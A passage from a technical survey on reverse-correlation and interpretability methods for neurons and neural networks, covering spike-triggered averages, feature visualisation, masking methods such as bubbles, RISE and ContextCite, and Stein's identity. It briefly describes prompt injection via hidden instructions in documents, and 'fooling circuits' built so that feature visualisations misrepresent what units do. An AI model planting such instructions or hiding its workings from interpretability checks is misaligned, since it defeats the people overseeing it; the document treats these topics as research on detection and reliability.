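| 4 | Four filters resembling the four subunits |
| 5 | Four filters resembling the subunits, and one of noise |

With enough filters, the method separates parts that the STA blends together, and the extra filter does no harm. However, the evidence is only that the learned filters look like the subunits. Measuring the angle between each filter and its subunit would have been more informative.

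The accuracy of the network's predictions was a poor guide to the number of parts in the cell. With one convolutional layer, accuracy stopped improving at about five filters. With two or three layers, accuracy was the same for any number of filters, even one. A network can therefore predict a cell's responses well without containing filters that correspond to the cell's parts.

Yan and colleagues then fitted networks with 32 filters to real ganglion cells from the salamander retina. In the example they show, at least 16 filters ended up close to zero. Many of the others were spots about 100 micrometres across, similar in size to the receptive fields of bipolar cells. To see what each filter responded to, they fed the network random noise and computed the filter's STA. Most of these averages were dark spots, as expected for a cell that responds to darkness, and a few were bright spots, which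 they interpret as inhibition.

Removing the near-zero filters left the predictions about as accurate as before, whereas removing the same number of filters at random reduced the correlation with the cell's responses to zero. The remaining filters therefore matter to the network, but this does not show that they correspond to bipolar cells. The large number of near-zero filters is not good evidence of that either, because most filters still ended up close to zero when Yan and colleagues replaced all the training pictures with irrelevant noise, which left the network nothing to learn.

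The method needed relatively few spikes. The example cell fired about 15,000, but 4,500 of them gave almost the same accuracy. With only 150 spikes, the correlation was still 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the full data, but the filters were much worse. The networks trained on noise also predicted responses to flashed photographs quite well, including some cases in which a cell stayed silent. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, with a blank screen between photographs to avoid adaptation. This made the test easier than continuous natural vision, where adaptation is one of the main reasons filters change.

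### Searching for the best input

Most work on single units in image networks uses *activation maximisation* rather than averaging. This method searches for the image that activates a unit most, usually starting from random noise. Each step computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. The image produced after many steps is often called a *feature visualisation*.

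The search does not require gradients. In *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, Tsai and Cox (2015) wanted a method that would also work on biological neurons, where only the response is available. Their program measures the responses to a batch of random pictures, then draws the next batch from a distribution shifted towards those that produced the strongest responses. All pictures have the same length |x|, because otherwise the search would simply increase the contrast.

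They allow 100 trials per pixel, or 78,400 for a 28 by 28 image. The rule of thumb for the STA is 100 spikes per pixel, so the two methods need similar amounts of data for one unit. But the STA can use the same noise for every unit in a network at once, whereas the search must be repeated for each unit.

For a linear unit, the best picture is the filter itself, so both methods give the same answer, but they differ for other units. In the table, w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular filters of length 1 with outputs u₁ and u₂. The noise is Gaussian with unit variance, and the search is limited to pictures of length 28, about the length of a 784-pixel noise picture.

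| Response of the unit | Direction of the STA | Best picture |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(u₁) | w₁ | w₁ |
| u₁² | None | w₁ or −w₁ |
| The larger of u₁ and u₂ | w₁ + w₂ | w₁ or w₂ |
| u₁² + u₂² | None | Any mixture of w₁ and w₂ |
| ReLU(u₁) + 10·ReLU(u₂ − 6) | w₁ | Almost exactly w₂ |

Maximisation clearly does better in the second and third rows, where it finds a filter that the average cancels and separates two filters that the average blends. In the fourth row, the energy model of a complex cell, each run gives a different picture, and only repeated runs reveal that the unit responds to a whole family of pictures.

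The last row shows the opposite weakness. Under noise, u₂ exceeds 6 about once in a billion pictures, so in practice the unit responds to w₁ alone. The search still ends 84 degrees away from w₁ because the second term grows ten times as fast once it is active. Which answer describes the unit better depends on whether u₂ ever exceeds 6 for the pictures the unit normally receives.

Any such search can also stop at a local peak, so Tsai and Cox repeat theirs from different starting points, as Sharpee and colleagues did.

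### How far to trust the pictures

Feature visualisations often look meaningful, showing dog faces, feathers or wheels. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether these images help people predict how a unit will respond. They took photographs that strongly activate a unit in the network InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels, in the average colour of the pixels it hid. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

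Before answering, one group saw nine feature visualisations of the unit. Other groups saw nine photographs that activate it strongly, a mixture of the two, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. A control group saw no examples.

The control group was right 60 per cent of the time, presumably because covering the main object is usually a good guess. Feature visualisations raised this to 67 per cent, and the other kinds of examples gave between 66 and 67 per cent. The two lead researchers also took the test and did no better with visualisations than with photographs. A visualisation therefore gives some information, but no more than a set of photographs, even though it is supposed to isolate the feature that causes the response. The test covered only photographs near the top of each unit's range, where visualisations ought to be most useful.

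Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualisation can even be unrelated to what the unit normally does. They built a *fooling circuit* from six units. Suppose one existing unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. A small added classifier distinguishes photographs from artificial pictures. For a photograph, it passes the feather signal to a new output unit and blocks the doughnut signal. For an artificial picture, it does the reverse. The output unit responds to feathers in every ordinary photograph, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

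When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a second network, ResNet-50, they added filters that stay inactive for all natural images and become active only at the extreme activations that a search produces, much like the second term in the last row of the table. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualisation, and accuracy did not change.

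The first trick would probably work against white noise too. The added classifier has to recognise every stage of a search that begins with random noise, so it should also classify white noise as artificial. The STA of the output unit would then describe the doughnut unit.

Such circuits are unlikely to occur in an ordinary network, and Geirhos and colleagues present them only to show what is possible. Their test of unmodified networks matters more in practice. If a visualisation for "cat" explains how a network processes cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. But they found that the networks process visualisations and photographs along largely different paths. They also prove that visualisations are guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, so one needs to know a good deal about a network before relying on them.

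*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) improves the method with a technique called MACO and applies it to *concepts* extracted from a network's activity instead of to individual units. The resulting pictures are meant to explain concepts, but they still have to pass the same tests as pictures of units.

### The sentences that activate a unit most

Language models take text as input, and white noise has no obvious equivalent in text. Random strings of words would hardly ever form sentences, so researchers usually run a large collection of real text through the model and read the passages that activate a unit most.

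This procedure has the same parts as reverse correlation, though it is not normally described that way. The text collection is the stimulus ensemble, and the top passages correspond to the stimuli that preceded spikes, if only very high activations count as spikes. Instead of averaging these passages, a reader looks for what they have in common. The comparison suggests that the result should depend on the ensemble, as it does for neurons. This dependence may be a bigger problem here, because the features of natural text are strongly correlated and no one has a complete list of them that could be used to correct for the correlations.

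Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found exactly this dependence. BERT is an early language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, one for each unit in its last layer. The researchers passed 624,712 sentences from four collections through it and read the ten that activated a unit most in each collection. For unit 221, the results were:

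| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They describe an event and begin with its date |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket or case |

Anyone who had read only the first set might have called 221 a unit for song titles.

Other units showed the same effect. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were a unit's top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences but in only 14 per cent of the random sets, so the patterns are mostly real properties of the sentences.

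The researchers also tested random directions, which are sums of all 768 activations with random weights, and found a pattern in 82 per cent of cases. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that a unit has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest in any given direction often come from one cluster, and most of what they have in common may be unrelated to that direction. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest cluster differs between them. Differences between annotators also contributed, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

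Reading only the top ten sentences also ignores nearly all of the data, since they make up 0.006 per cent of the Quora collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also used the whole range, sorting each collection into five equal groups by a unit's activation and checking whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within one collection, 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent showed one in all four collections, which is still far more than the less than one in a million expected by chance if the collections are independent. So some units do have a consistent relation to particular words, but most of the relations found in one collection do not carry over to the others.

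They advise testing every interpretation on several collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) applies this to units that promote one particular next word. Its prompts came from the Pile, a text collection with many different subsets, and each unit's most strongly activating prompts came from at least two of these subsets. This is a fairly weak test, given how much the patterns differed between BERT's four collections. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur for a unit whose highest activations are confined to one kind of text.

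Units of this kind allow a stronger check because the hypothesis covers both what activates the unit and how the unit affects the output. *Attention heads* are the parts of the model that bring in information from earlier words, and the researchers switched off the heads linked to these units. The probability of the predicted word fell more in prompts where the head had been active. An intervention like this can contradict an interpretation in ways that reading more examples from the same collection can't.

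### A microprocessor as a test case

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience analyses to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers completely understand the chip, which has about 3,500 transistors, so the results could be checked against a known answer. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

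Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor that ran video games. Some removals stopped only one game, because the missing transistors perform small general operations that the other games did not need. In a brain, the same result might have been taken as evidence of an area specialized for that game. Another analysis compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. Some transistors appeared to be tuned to brightness, although none has the function of representing it. Jonas and Kording concluded that the analyses found real structure in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information.

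Neurons are noisier, slower and more parallel than a processor, so a method might suit them and still fail on a processor. Jonas and Kording acknowledge these differences, but argue that a method ought to work on a simple system that we understand before we rely on it for something as complex and poorly understood as the brain.

One can also object that the experiment was not a fair test of reverse correlation. The three games were a very small and highly structured set of stimuli, and no one fed the chip random inputs. A processor's transistors also depend on stored data and the current instruction, so they are not transducers in Ringach and Shapley's sense, and reverse correlation was never meant for them. Units in an image classifier are much closer to transducers, since their activation depends only on the current picture. But apparent tuning, like the transistors' tuning to brightness,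 is a problem for them too, because a unit's activity can closely follow a feature of the input that the rest of the network does not use. The only way to find out whether the network uses the feature is to change the unit and observe the output.

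## Random masks, from digits to prompts

Another variant of reverse correlation finds which parts of an input matter by hiding some of them. The experimenter covers random parts of a real picture, records the response, and averages the masks instead of added noise. A *random mask* m has one number for each pixel, 1 where the picture shows and 0 where it does not. If the picture is s, the observer sees mᵢ·sᵢ at pixel i. The same idea works for sounds and for the text given to a language model.

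### Faces seen through holes

In *Bubbles*, Gosselin and Schyns (2001) proposed a general method for finding out which visual information people use to categorise faces, objects and scenes. The "bubbles" are round, soft-edged holes in a grey screen that covers the picture.

Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, used it with 45 students and photographs of ten people, each with a neutral and a happy expression. One group had to name the person, another to say whether the face was male or female, and a third to say whether it was expressive. The procedure was:

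1. Split each photograph into six layers, from coarse shading to fine detail, and keep the coarsest as a constant background.
2. Cover the other five layers with grey and cut holes in random places. Finer layers get smaller holes but more of them, so that a similar area shows in each.
3. Add up the layers and show the result. Adjust the number of holes so that the participant is right 75 per cent of the time.
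4. For each location, divide the number of correct trials on which it was visible by the number of all trials on which it was visible.

If a location makes no difference, its ratio is 0.75, the same as the overall score. A clearly higher ratio means that seeing the location helped. Participants needed 33 holes on average to name the person, 20 to judge the sex and 15 to judge the expression. In the finest layer, the eyes, mouth and chin helped participants name the person, the mouth helped them judge the expression, and only the eye on the left of the picture helped them judge the sex.

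Each participant did 1,000 trials, and the researchers used the last 500. White-noise experiments usually need more, but the holes here are large, so the maps are coarse and take fewer trials to estimate. Added noise might need just as few if the experimenter blurred it to the same degree.

### What masks cannot recover

If the observer is linear with template w, its response to the masked picture depends on the sum of wᵢ·mᵢ·sᵢ over all pixels, where mᵢ is the mask's value at pixel i and sᵢ is the picture's. Only the mask changes from trial to trial, so it acts as the stimulus and the products wᵢ·sᵢ act as the template. An average of masks can therefore recover only these products. Where the picture is blank, sᵢ is zero, so the product is zero whatever the observer's weight.

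Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, derived the corresponding result for an observer who has to tell two pictures apart. Let d be the difference between the pictures. For an unbiased linear observer, the expected map is

u + v·[b ∗ b ∗ (w∘d)]

where w∘d is the list of products wᵢ·dᵢ, b is the shape of a hole, ∗ stands for blurring, and u and v are constants. The map is blurred twice, once because the holes are blurred and once because the experimenter averages blurred masks.

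In an example small enough to calculate by hand, picture A is (1, 1, 0) and picture B is (1, 0, 1), so the first pixel is a landmark that is the same in both. A mask shows each pixel half of the time. The first observer answers "A" if the weighted sum exceeds 0.25. The second answers "A" if the sum is positive, answers "B" if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero.

| Pixel | Picture A | Picture B | First observer's weight | Second observer's weight | Correct when the pixel is visible (either observer) |
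|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 87.5% |

Seeing the landmark makes the first observer much more likely to answer "A", which helps with picture A and hurts just as much with picture B. Both observers are still right 75 per cent of the time overall, so the landmark seems irrelevant to both. A classification image from added Gaussian noise would show the landmark's weight. An experimenter can also use the formula to calculate the bubbles map from a classification image, but not the other way round, so Murray and Gold see no reason to use bubbles with linear observers.

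Gosselin and Schyns, who devised the method, replied that one can recover the template by using single-pixel holes and dividing the map by d. Murray and Gold (2004) summarise and answer this argument in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*. The division does not help with the landmark, where d is zero, and it works badly where d is small. At a pixel where the pictures differ by 0.01, the division magnifies the sampling error a hundred times as much as at a pixel where they differ by 1. Such pixels matter in practice, since people often use parts of a picture that contain no information about the answer, as Ahumada did with the fixed line in the vernier task.

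Gosselin and Schyns also objected that a linear observer is too simple a model to determine how people should study recognition. The objection is fair as applied to people, but it does not justify the map, because no one has worked out what the map measures when the observer is not linear. The map could then include a landmark that helps someone judge the position of another line, even though the landmark alone carries no information about the answer.

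### Fragments can change the strategy

People who see only fragments may also use them differently than they would use a whole picture. Gosselin and Schyns tested for this in their original study by showing people whole faces, faces reduced to the regions that the bubbles had marked as helpful, and faces reduced to the remaining regions. People did about as well with the helpful regions as with the whole face, and much worse with the rest. But all three kinds of picture had the same total contrast, so the helpful regions had more contrast by themselves than they had in the whole face. Similar scores also do not show that people used the same strategy. If a face has several features that would each be enough, people may normally use one and switch to another only when a mask hides it.

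Murray and Gold tested this with the *Kanizsa square*, an illusion in which four discs, each missing a wedge, suggest a square whose sides are not drawn. The discs are turned slightly so that the square looks fat or thin, and the observer says which. In a control condition, all the discs face the same way and no square appears.

An earlier experiment with added noise had mapped which parts of the picture people use in this task. With the illusory square, they used one or two whole sides, including the empty space between the discs. In the control condition, all three observers used only one disc, as did five more people tested later. Murray and Gold gave the task to three students, who saw each picture through about 30 holes. In the control condition, every student's map had peaks at two or three discs rather than one. With the illusory square, one student used a single disc instead of a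 whole side. The empty space could not appear in any map, because a hole over a blank region shows nothing.

All eight people in the noise experiments used one disc, but none of the three students did so here. Three is a small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The students probably used whichever disc a hole revealed.

In their reply, Gosselin and Schyns reported a face task in which noise and bubbles gave roughly similar maps. Murray and Gold disputed the reply's calculation of the classification image, and pointed out that finding no change of strategy in one task does not refute evidence of a change in another. A second experiment in the reply used 400 to 700 tiny holes, whereas most bubbles studies had used about 25 larger ones. With so many holes, part of every feature is nearly always visible, so observers have little reason to change strategy.

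The two sides nearly agree on this last point. Murray and Gold's own remedy is to multiply each pixel by Gaussian noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The whole picture then stays visible, and for a linear observer the map contains the same information as before.

More recent data support the bubbles maps to some extent. Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, showed people photographs for a tenth of a second and asked which of two objects they had seen. About 36,000 trials with masked versions of 40 photographs gave a map for each one. The researchers then showed only the regions that the maps marked as most useful, and compared accuracy picture by picture with accuracy on the intact photographs:

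| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreement with intact photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The object without its background | 93% | 0.38 |
| The most useful regions according to bubbles | 83% | 0.56 |

People recognised the object alone more easily, but the regions from bubbles better predicted which intact photographs they would get wrong. The maps therefore reflect something about normal recognition, although an agreement of 0.56 is low enough that people's strategies may well have changed. The two kinds of picture also did not show exactly the same number of pixels.

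### Digits, sounds and sleep stages

Thoret, Andrillon, Léger and Pressnitzer (2021) proposed a method for trained classifiers that works with either kind of noise. They mask training samples with bubbles or add noise to them, then record the classifier's decisions. If the training set is unavailable, they generate noisy samples instead.

They distinguish *discriminative information*, the part of the input that has the most weight in the decision, from *represented information*, the features most typical of each category. For example, the strokes that a 3 and an 8 share are typical of both digits but do little to tell them apart.

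Gosselin and Schyns had made a similar distinction for people. In their terms, a classification image shows what the observer represents, and bubbles show the part of that representation that the picture makes useful. For a linear observer, the first corresponds to wᵢ and the second to wᵢ·dᵢ.

Thoret and colleagues tried the method on three classifiers:

- a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits
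- a *support vector machine* that tells speech from music, by drawing a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either
- a *random forest* that identifies sleep stages from neurophysiological recordings, by letting many decision trees vote

A method that needs only decisions is useful for models like the random forest. The forest's output jumps when the input crosses a threshold and is otherwise constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to explain its decisions.

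The researchers found the resulting features easy to interpret in all three cases. This is weak evidence, since Borji and Lin's maps looked like digits but classified them poorly. The more useful quantitative comparison showed that the method can match leading interpretation methods, but only for convolutional networks, so it provides little evidence about the sound and sleep classifiers.

*Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* applies the method to classifiers that judge from a voice whether the speaker has missed sleep. The researchers computed a classification image for each classifier using between 9,800 and 20,000 noise samples. They drew the noise only from the combinations of features that vary most across real recordings, which makes the search more efficient. But as with Borji and Lin's structured noise, some of the structure in the result may come from the recordings. They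 call the result "discriminative information" and note that they earlier called it "represented features". The terms are evidently not settled, so a reader has to check what the researchers averaged.

### Masks weighted by a network's score

The best-known masking method for image classifiers came from computer vision. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, explain a network's answer to one particular photograph. Their procedure for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is:

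1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the photograph, with smooth transitions between cells, and crop it at a random position.
3. Multiply the photograph by this mask and record the network's score f for the class in question.
4. Repeat with N masks and average the masks, each weighted by its score.

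The importance of pixel i is

Sᵢ = [f(s∘m₁)·m₁ᵢ + … + f(s∘m_N)·m_Nᵢ] / (N·E[mᵢ])

where mₖᵢ is the value of the k-th mask at pixel i. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, this is an estimate of the network's average score when pixel i is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) also shows. A pixel that makes no difference therefore gets the average score over all masks instead of zero, and only differences between pixels are meaningful.

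The bubbles method computes the same quantity, but replaces the score with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Petsiuk and colleagues do not cite bubbles or any other work on reverse correlation, so they seem to have arrived at the formula independently. They present the formula as a way to measure the effect of obscuring parts of an image without access to the network's interior.

RISE used 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. With 49 cells, this is about 80 and 160 masks per cell, close to the physiologists' rule of 100 spikes per dimension. Masking all 50,176 pixels independently would take far more masks. One of the maps shows that ResNet50 recognised the white sheep in a photograph but mistook the black one for a cow.

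To compare methods, the researchers removed pixels from a photograph in order of importance and measured how fast the score fell (deletion). They also started from a blurred photograph and restored the most important pixels first (insertion). Both scores are areas under a curve. These are the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
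|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME, which fits a linear model to random changes of one picture | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses the network's activations and gradients | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| A grey square moved across the picture | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE was also best on VGG16. The comparison with LIME is not quite fair because LIME had only 1,000 samples. In another test, the most important pixel had to lie on the object that the network had named. For one collection of photographs, RISE did best on VGG16 with 87 per cent, but on ResNet50 it scored 89 per cent, slightly behind the 91 per cent of a method that uses the network's activations. This test penalises a correct map if the network relies on the background, such as the road under a car.

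### Deleting sentences from a prompt

A language model converts each *token*, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. Adding Gaussian noise to those numbers would usually produce a list that corresponds to no word. Deleting text is easier and leaves a prompt that a person can still read.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use random deletion to find out which parts of a document led a model to write a particular statement. They split the document into d passages, usually sentences, and proceed as follows:

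1. Let the model answer a question about the full document, and choose a statement from the answer.
2. Delete a random set of sentences, each with a probability of one half. Record this as a list v with a 1 for every sentence kept and a 0 for every one deleted.
3. Compute the probability p that the model would write the same statement from what remains, and convert it to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, whereas log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
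4. Repeat n times, and fit the log-odds with the formula a + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d.

The weight wⱼ is the score of sentence j. With very many deletions, ordinary least squares would make wⱼ equal to the average log-odds when the sentence is present minus the average when it is absent. The weights would then form a classification image with one "pixel" per sentence.

Each deletion requires another run of the model, so the researchers want to use few of them. In their example about the weather in Antarctica, the document has 98 sentences and they make only 32 deletions. The formula has 99 unknown numbers, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the 32 results perfectly. To choose one, the researchers use *LASSO*, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |w_d| that sets most weights to zero. The method works if only a few sentences matter, which they found to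 be common. In the example, two sentences account for most of the effect.

They tested the method with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of two sets of questions and one set of news articles to summarise. With 32 deletions, it matched or beat rankings based on the model's attention, on gradients, on similarity of meaning, and on deleting one sentence at a time. With 64 to 256 deletions, it could improve further. Rankings based on attention were nearly as good for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini.

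In *prompt injection*, someone hides an instruction to the model in a document. When such an attack had worked, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential passage more than 95 per cent of the time. Finding the instruction is an easier problem than most, because a successful injection is a single passage with a large effect.

A high score means that a passage caused the statement, but the passage may not support it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence should still get a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore give the model only the highest-scoring passages and ask it whether the statement follows from them. Llama-3-8B judged the correctness of its own answers substantially better this way than with the whole document.

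The linear formula can hide how passages work together. Suppose two sentences contain the same fact and the model needs only one of them. Its log-odds are 4.6 if at least one is present (a probability of 99 per cent) and −4.6 if both are gone (1 per cent). In another document, the model needs both sentences to reach its answer, so the log-odds are 4.6 only if both are present. Without the LASSO penalty, the fit gives these weights:

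| | Weight of each sentence | Effect of deleting one sentence from the full document |
|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is enough | 4.6 | 0 |
| The model needs both | 4.6 | −9.2 |

The weights are the same in both cases, and only the constant a differs. Deleting one sentence at a time distinguishes the cases but would make both duplicates look useless. The Antarctica example does not have this problem, because the effect of deleting both important sentences is close to the sum of their separate effects.

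### Is a masked input still a fair test?

A photograph with grey patches and a document with half its sentences missing are *off-distribution inputs*, though less so than white noise. The damage itself may affect a network's output, as well as the loss of information. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may classify an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. They also avoid masking pixels one by one, because small scattered changes can drastically alter a network's score. Large, smooth patches reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

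The RISE paper's own tests show that a map's score also depends on how pixels are hidden. In the insertion test, every method scored higher when starting from a blurred photograph than from a plain background. In the deletion test, blurring small regions did little to hide them, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. RISE may also have an advantage in the deletion test, since it builds its maps from darkened pictures and the test darkens pictures too.

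In text, deleting the sentence that identifies a woman can leave the next one beginning with an unexplained "She". The deleted sentence's weight then includes its effect on how the model processes the next sentence. ContextCite could replace passages with a placeholder instead, but the resulting text would be unusual in a different way.

One of the tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues addresses the objection directly. They fitted the formula to documents with about half the sentences missing, then deleted only the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences from the full document. The shortened document was much more like a normal one, and the probability of the statement still fell at least as much as with the competing methods. For a single sentence, no method can beat trying each deletion in turn. In their other test, they used the weights to predict the effect of new random deletions.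 The predictions were accurate, but the test documents had sentences removed in the same way as the ones used for fitting, so this result doesn't show whether the weights are accurate for intact documents.

For images, Muzellec and colleagues compared 12 ways of computing importance maps on 11 types of network. For the same photograph, maps made by different methods on one network differed much more than maps made by one method on separately trained copies of a network. At least some of the maps must therefore reflect the method more than the network. They propose to choose between maps by showing only the regions that a map marks as important and checking whether the pattern of right and wrong answers matches the pattern for intact pictures. A map can fail this test even if accuracy stays high, as the pictures of objects without their background did with people.

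## Noise around one input and its relation to the gradient

Weak noise makes small changes to an input, whereas masks make large ones. The *gradient* of a network also describes the effect of small changes, since it lists the rate at which the output changes with each input value. Anyone who has a copy of the network can compute the gradient exactly with one *backward pass*, which applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers. Noise takes many more runs and gives only an estimate, but it can still be useful on artificial networks because an average over noise measures something slightly different from a gradient and also works on systems whose gradient is zero, undefined or inaccessible.

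### Stein's identity

Let f(x) be an output of a network, such as its score for one class, and let x be Gaussian white noise with variance σ². If f has no jumps and does not grow too fast, then

E[x·f(x)] = σ²·E[∇f(x)]

where ∇f is the gradient. The left side is the average of the noise pictures, each multiplied by the output it produced. The right side contains the network's gradient, averaged over the same noise pictures. This is *Stein's identity*.

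The proof treats one pixel at a time. The slope of the bell curve p(x) is −x·p(x)/σ², so x·p(x) equals −σ²·p′(x). For a single input value, this gives

E[x·f(x)] = ∫ x·f(x)·p(x) dx = −σ²·∫ f(x)·p′(x) dx = σ²·∫ f′(x)·p(x) dx

The last step is integration by parts. The boundary terms vanish because p falls to zero much faster than f grows. *Second order Stein* (2018) notes that some authors call the identity Gaussian integration by parts.

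If a unit has a single filter, so that f(x) = g(w·x), its gradient is g′(w·x)·w and Stein's identity reduces to the theorem for the STA. The identity also covers networks that no single filter can describe, where the response-weighted average of white noise still gives the network's mean gradient over noise pictures.

This makes the main objection to white-noise maps more precise: the average includes none of the gradients at pictures of digits.

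The same proof works for other smooth probability densities, with −∇ln p(x) in place of x/σ². *Hessian Estimation via Stein's Identity in Black-Box Problems* (2021) states the identity in this general form. The identity does not cover binary pixels, because they have no smooth density.

### Smoothing the network

To study one real picture x, we can keep it fixed, add noise ε and average over the noise. Let f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] be the average output for noisy copies of x. As a function of x, f_σ is a blurred version of f, and its gradient is

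∇f_σ(x) = E[ε·f(x + ε)]/σ²

This is Stein's identity with the noise centred on x instead of on grey. It requires only the outputs of the network.

A ReLU unit with one input, f(x) = max(0, x), outputs 0 at x = −0.5 and still does after a tiny change, so its gradient there is 0. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 raises the input above zero in 31 per cent of cases. The slope is 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest, so the smoothed gradient is 0.31. With σ = 0.1, the noise would have to be five standard deviations above its mean to activate the unit, so the smoothed gradient is practically zero. Neither the gradient nor the smoothed gradient is more correct, because the first describes infinitely small changes and the second describes changes of roughly size σ.

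Smoothing also helps when the gradient is erratic. The function f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(100x) never differs from x by more than 0.1, but its gradient varies between −9 and 11. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed gradient is 1 to many decimal places everywhere.

The difference matters most for classifiers that output only a label. Let f be 1 if the label is "3" and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the boundary between "3" and the other labels. But f_σ(x), the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the label "3", changes smoothly with x. Suppose a classifier with one input switches to "3" at zero. At x = −0.5 with σ = 1, this probability is 0.31 and its slope is 0.35. The noise formula gives that slope from the labels alone, whereas averaging the gradients of any number of noisy copies gives zero.

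This also gives an exact meaning to the maps that Borji and Lin made from labels. If the noise is Gaussian, the average of the noise pictures labelled "3" equals σ² times the gradient of log f_σ at plain grey. The map therefore shows how slightly changing the grey background would change the share of noise pictures that the network labels "3".

### Second derivatives

Applying Stein's identity twice gives

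E[(xxᵀ − σ²I)·f(x)] = σ⁴·E[∇²f(x)]

Here xxᵀ is the matrix of all products xᵢxⱼ, and I is the identity matrix. The *Hessian*, ∇²f, is the matrix of second derivatives. It describes how the effect of one pixel changes with the brightness of another.

*Features and dimensions*, a study of motion-sensitive neurons in the fly, uses this result to explain why STC works. Dividing the left side by the mean response gives the second moment of the stimuli before spikes minus that of all stimuli. When the STA is zero, this difference equals the change in covariance. STC therefore finds the directions in which the response has nonzero average curvature. If a cell has only a few filters, its response can curve only in directions that are combinations of those filters.

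For the energy model u₁² + u₂² with σ = 1, the second derivative along each filter is 2 and the mean is 2, so the variance along each filter rises from 1 to 2, which matches the earlier calculation. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) simulates a unit that responds equally to a pattern and its negative. The correlation with the true filter was 0.061 for the STA and 0.989 for the leading STC direction.

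Noise can also reveal curvature that exact differentiation misses. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists. For example, two ReLU units with opposite filters of length 1 can produce |w·x|, which bends only where w·x = 0. The Hessian is zero at any picture one is likely to test, but the noise average gives a curvature of 0.80 along w when σ = 1.

*A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics* (2026) shows that, for a quadratic function, leaving out the term σ²I adds the sum of the curvatures in all directions to the estimate for each direction. Pixels that have no effect then seem to matter. Physiologists make the same correction when they compare the stimuli before spikes with the whole ensemble.

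The second-order identity holds only for Gaussian noise, but STC can be adapted to other spherically symmetric noise. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, prove that the variance then changes by the same amount in every direction that does not affect the cell. The relevant directions usually still stand out if one compares their variance with the variance in these irrelevant directions instead of the original variance.

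The *average gradient outer product*, E[∇f·∇fᵀ], is a similar-looking matrix that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used in 2024 to study how networks learn features. It averages products of first derivatives, whereas STC measures second derivatives. For functions of a single filter output u = w·x, with |w| = 1 and σ = 1, the table compares the strength of each matrix along w.

| f | Mean gradient (STA) | Mean second derivative (STC) | Average gradient outer product |
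|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u²/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −u²/2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| sin(5u) | Almost 0 | 0 | 12.5 |

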